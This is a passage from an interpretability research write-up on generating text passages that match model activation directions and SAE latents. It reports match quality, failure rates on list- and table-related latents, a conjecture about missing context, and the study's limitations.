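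On activations from new text, the best of 64 passages reached an average cosine similarity of 0.87, after the researchers subtracted the mean activation. Searching 10 million tokens of existing text reached 0.60, and natural language autoencoders reached 0.64 to 0.74. A cosine of 0.87 leaves roughly 24% of the activation's squared length outside the matched direction. Even a close match doesn't show which part of the passage matters.

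The method also failed on some SAE latents. The researchers tested it on 512 latents that they hadn't used in training, from a dictionary of about 131,000. With eight attempts per latent, it failed to activate 11.3% of them, and 6.5% remained inactive in all 64 attempts. It failed on 29% of latents related to lists and tables, but on only 0.1% of those related to topics.

A language model that saw examples of text activating these latents could write more, so suitable texts do exist. De Schamphelaere and colleagues therefore conjecture that a single direction sometimes doesn't contain enough information about the context in which its latent is active. For example, a latent for the third item in a list might depend on a whole layout that the direction alone doesn't specify. If the conjecture is right, any method that reads one direction at a time, including natural language autoencoders, would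 struggle with the same latents.

The failures could have less general explanations. They were more common for rare latents, which may need more training, and the results come from one layer of one model. The training also rewarded the single best match, so the passages were less varied than real examples. Labels written from these passages fit only 38% of new texts that activate a latent, compared with 71% for labels written from existing text. Even if the conjecture is right, it applies only to methods that use the direction alone. A researcher who also has texts that activate the latent can recover the missing context from them.
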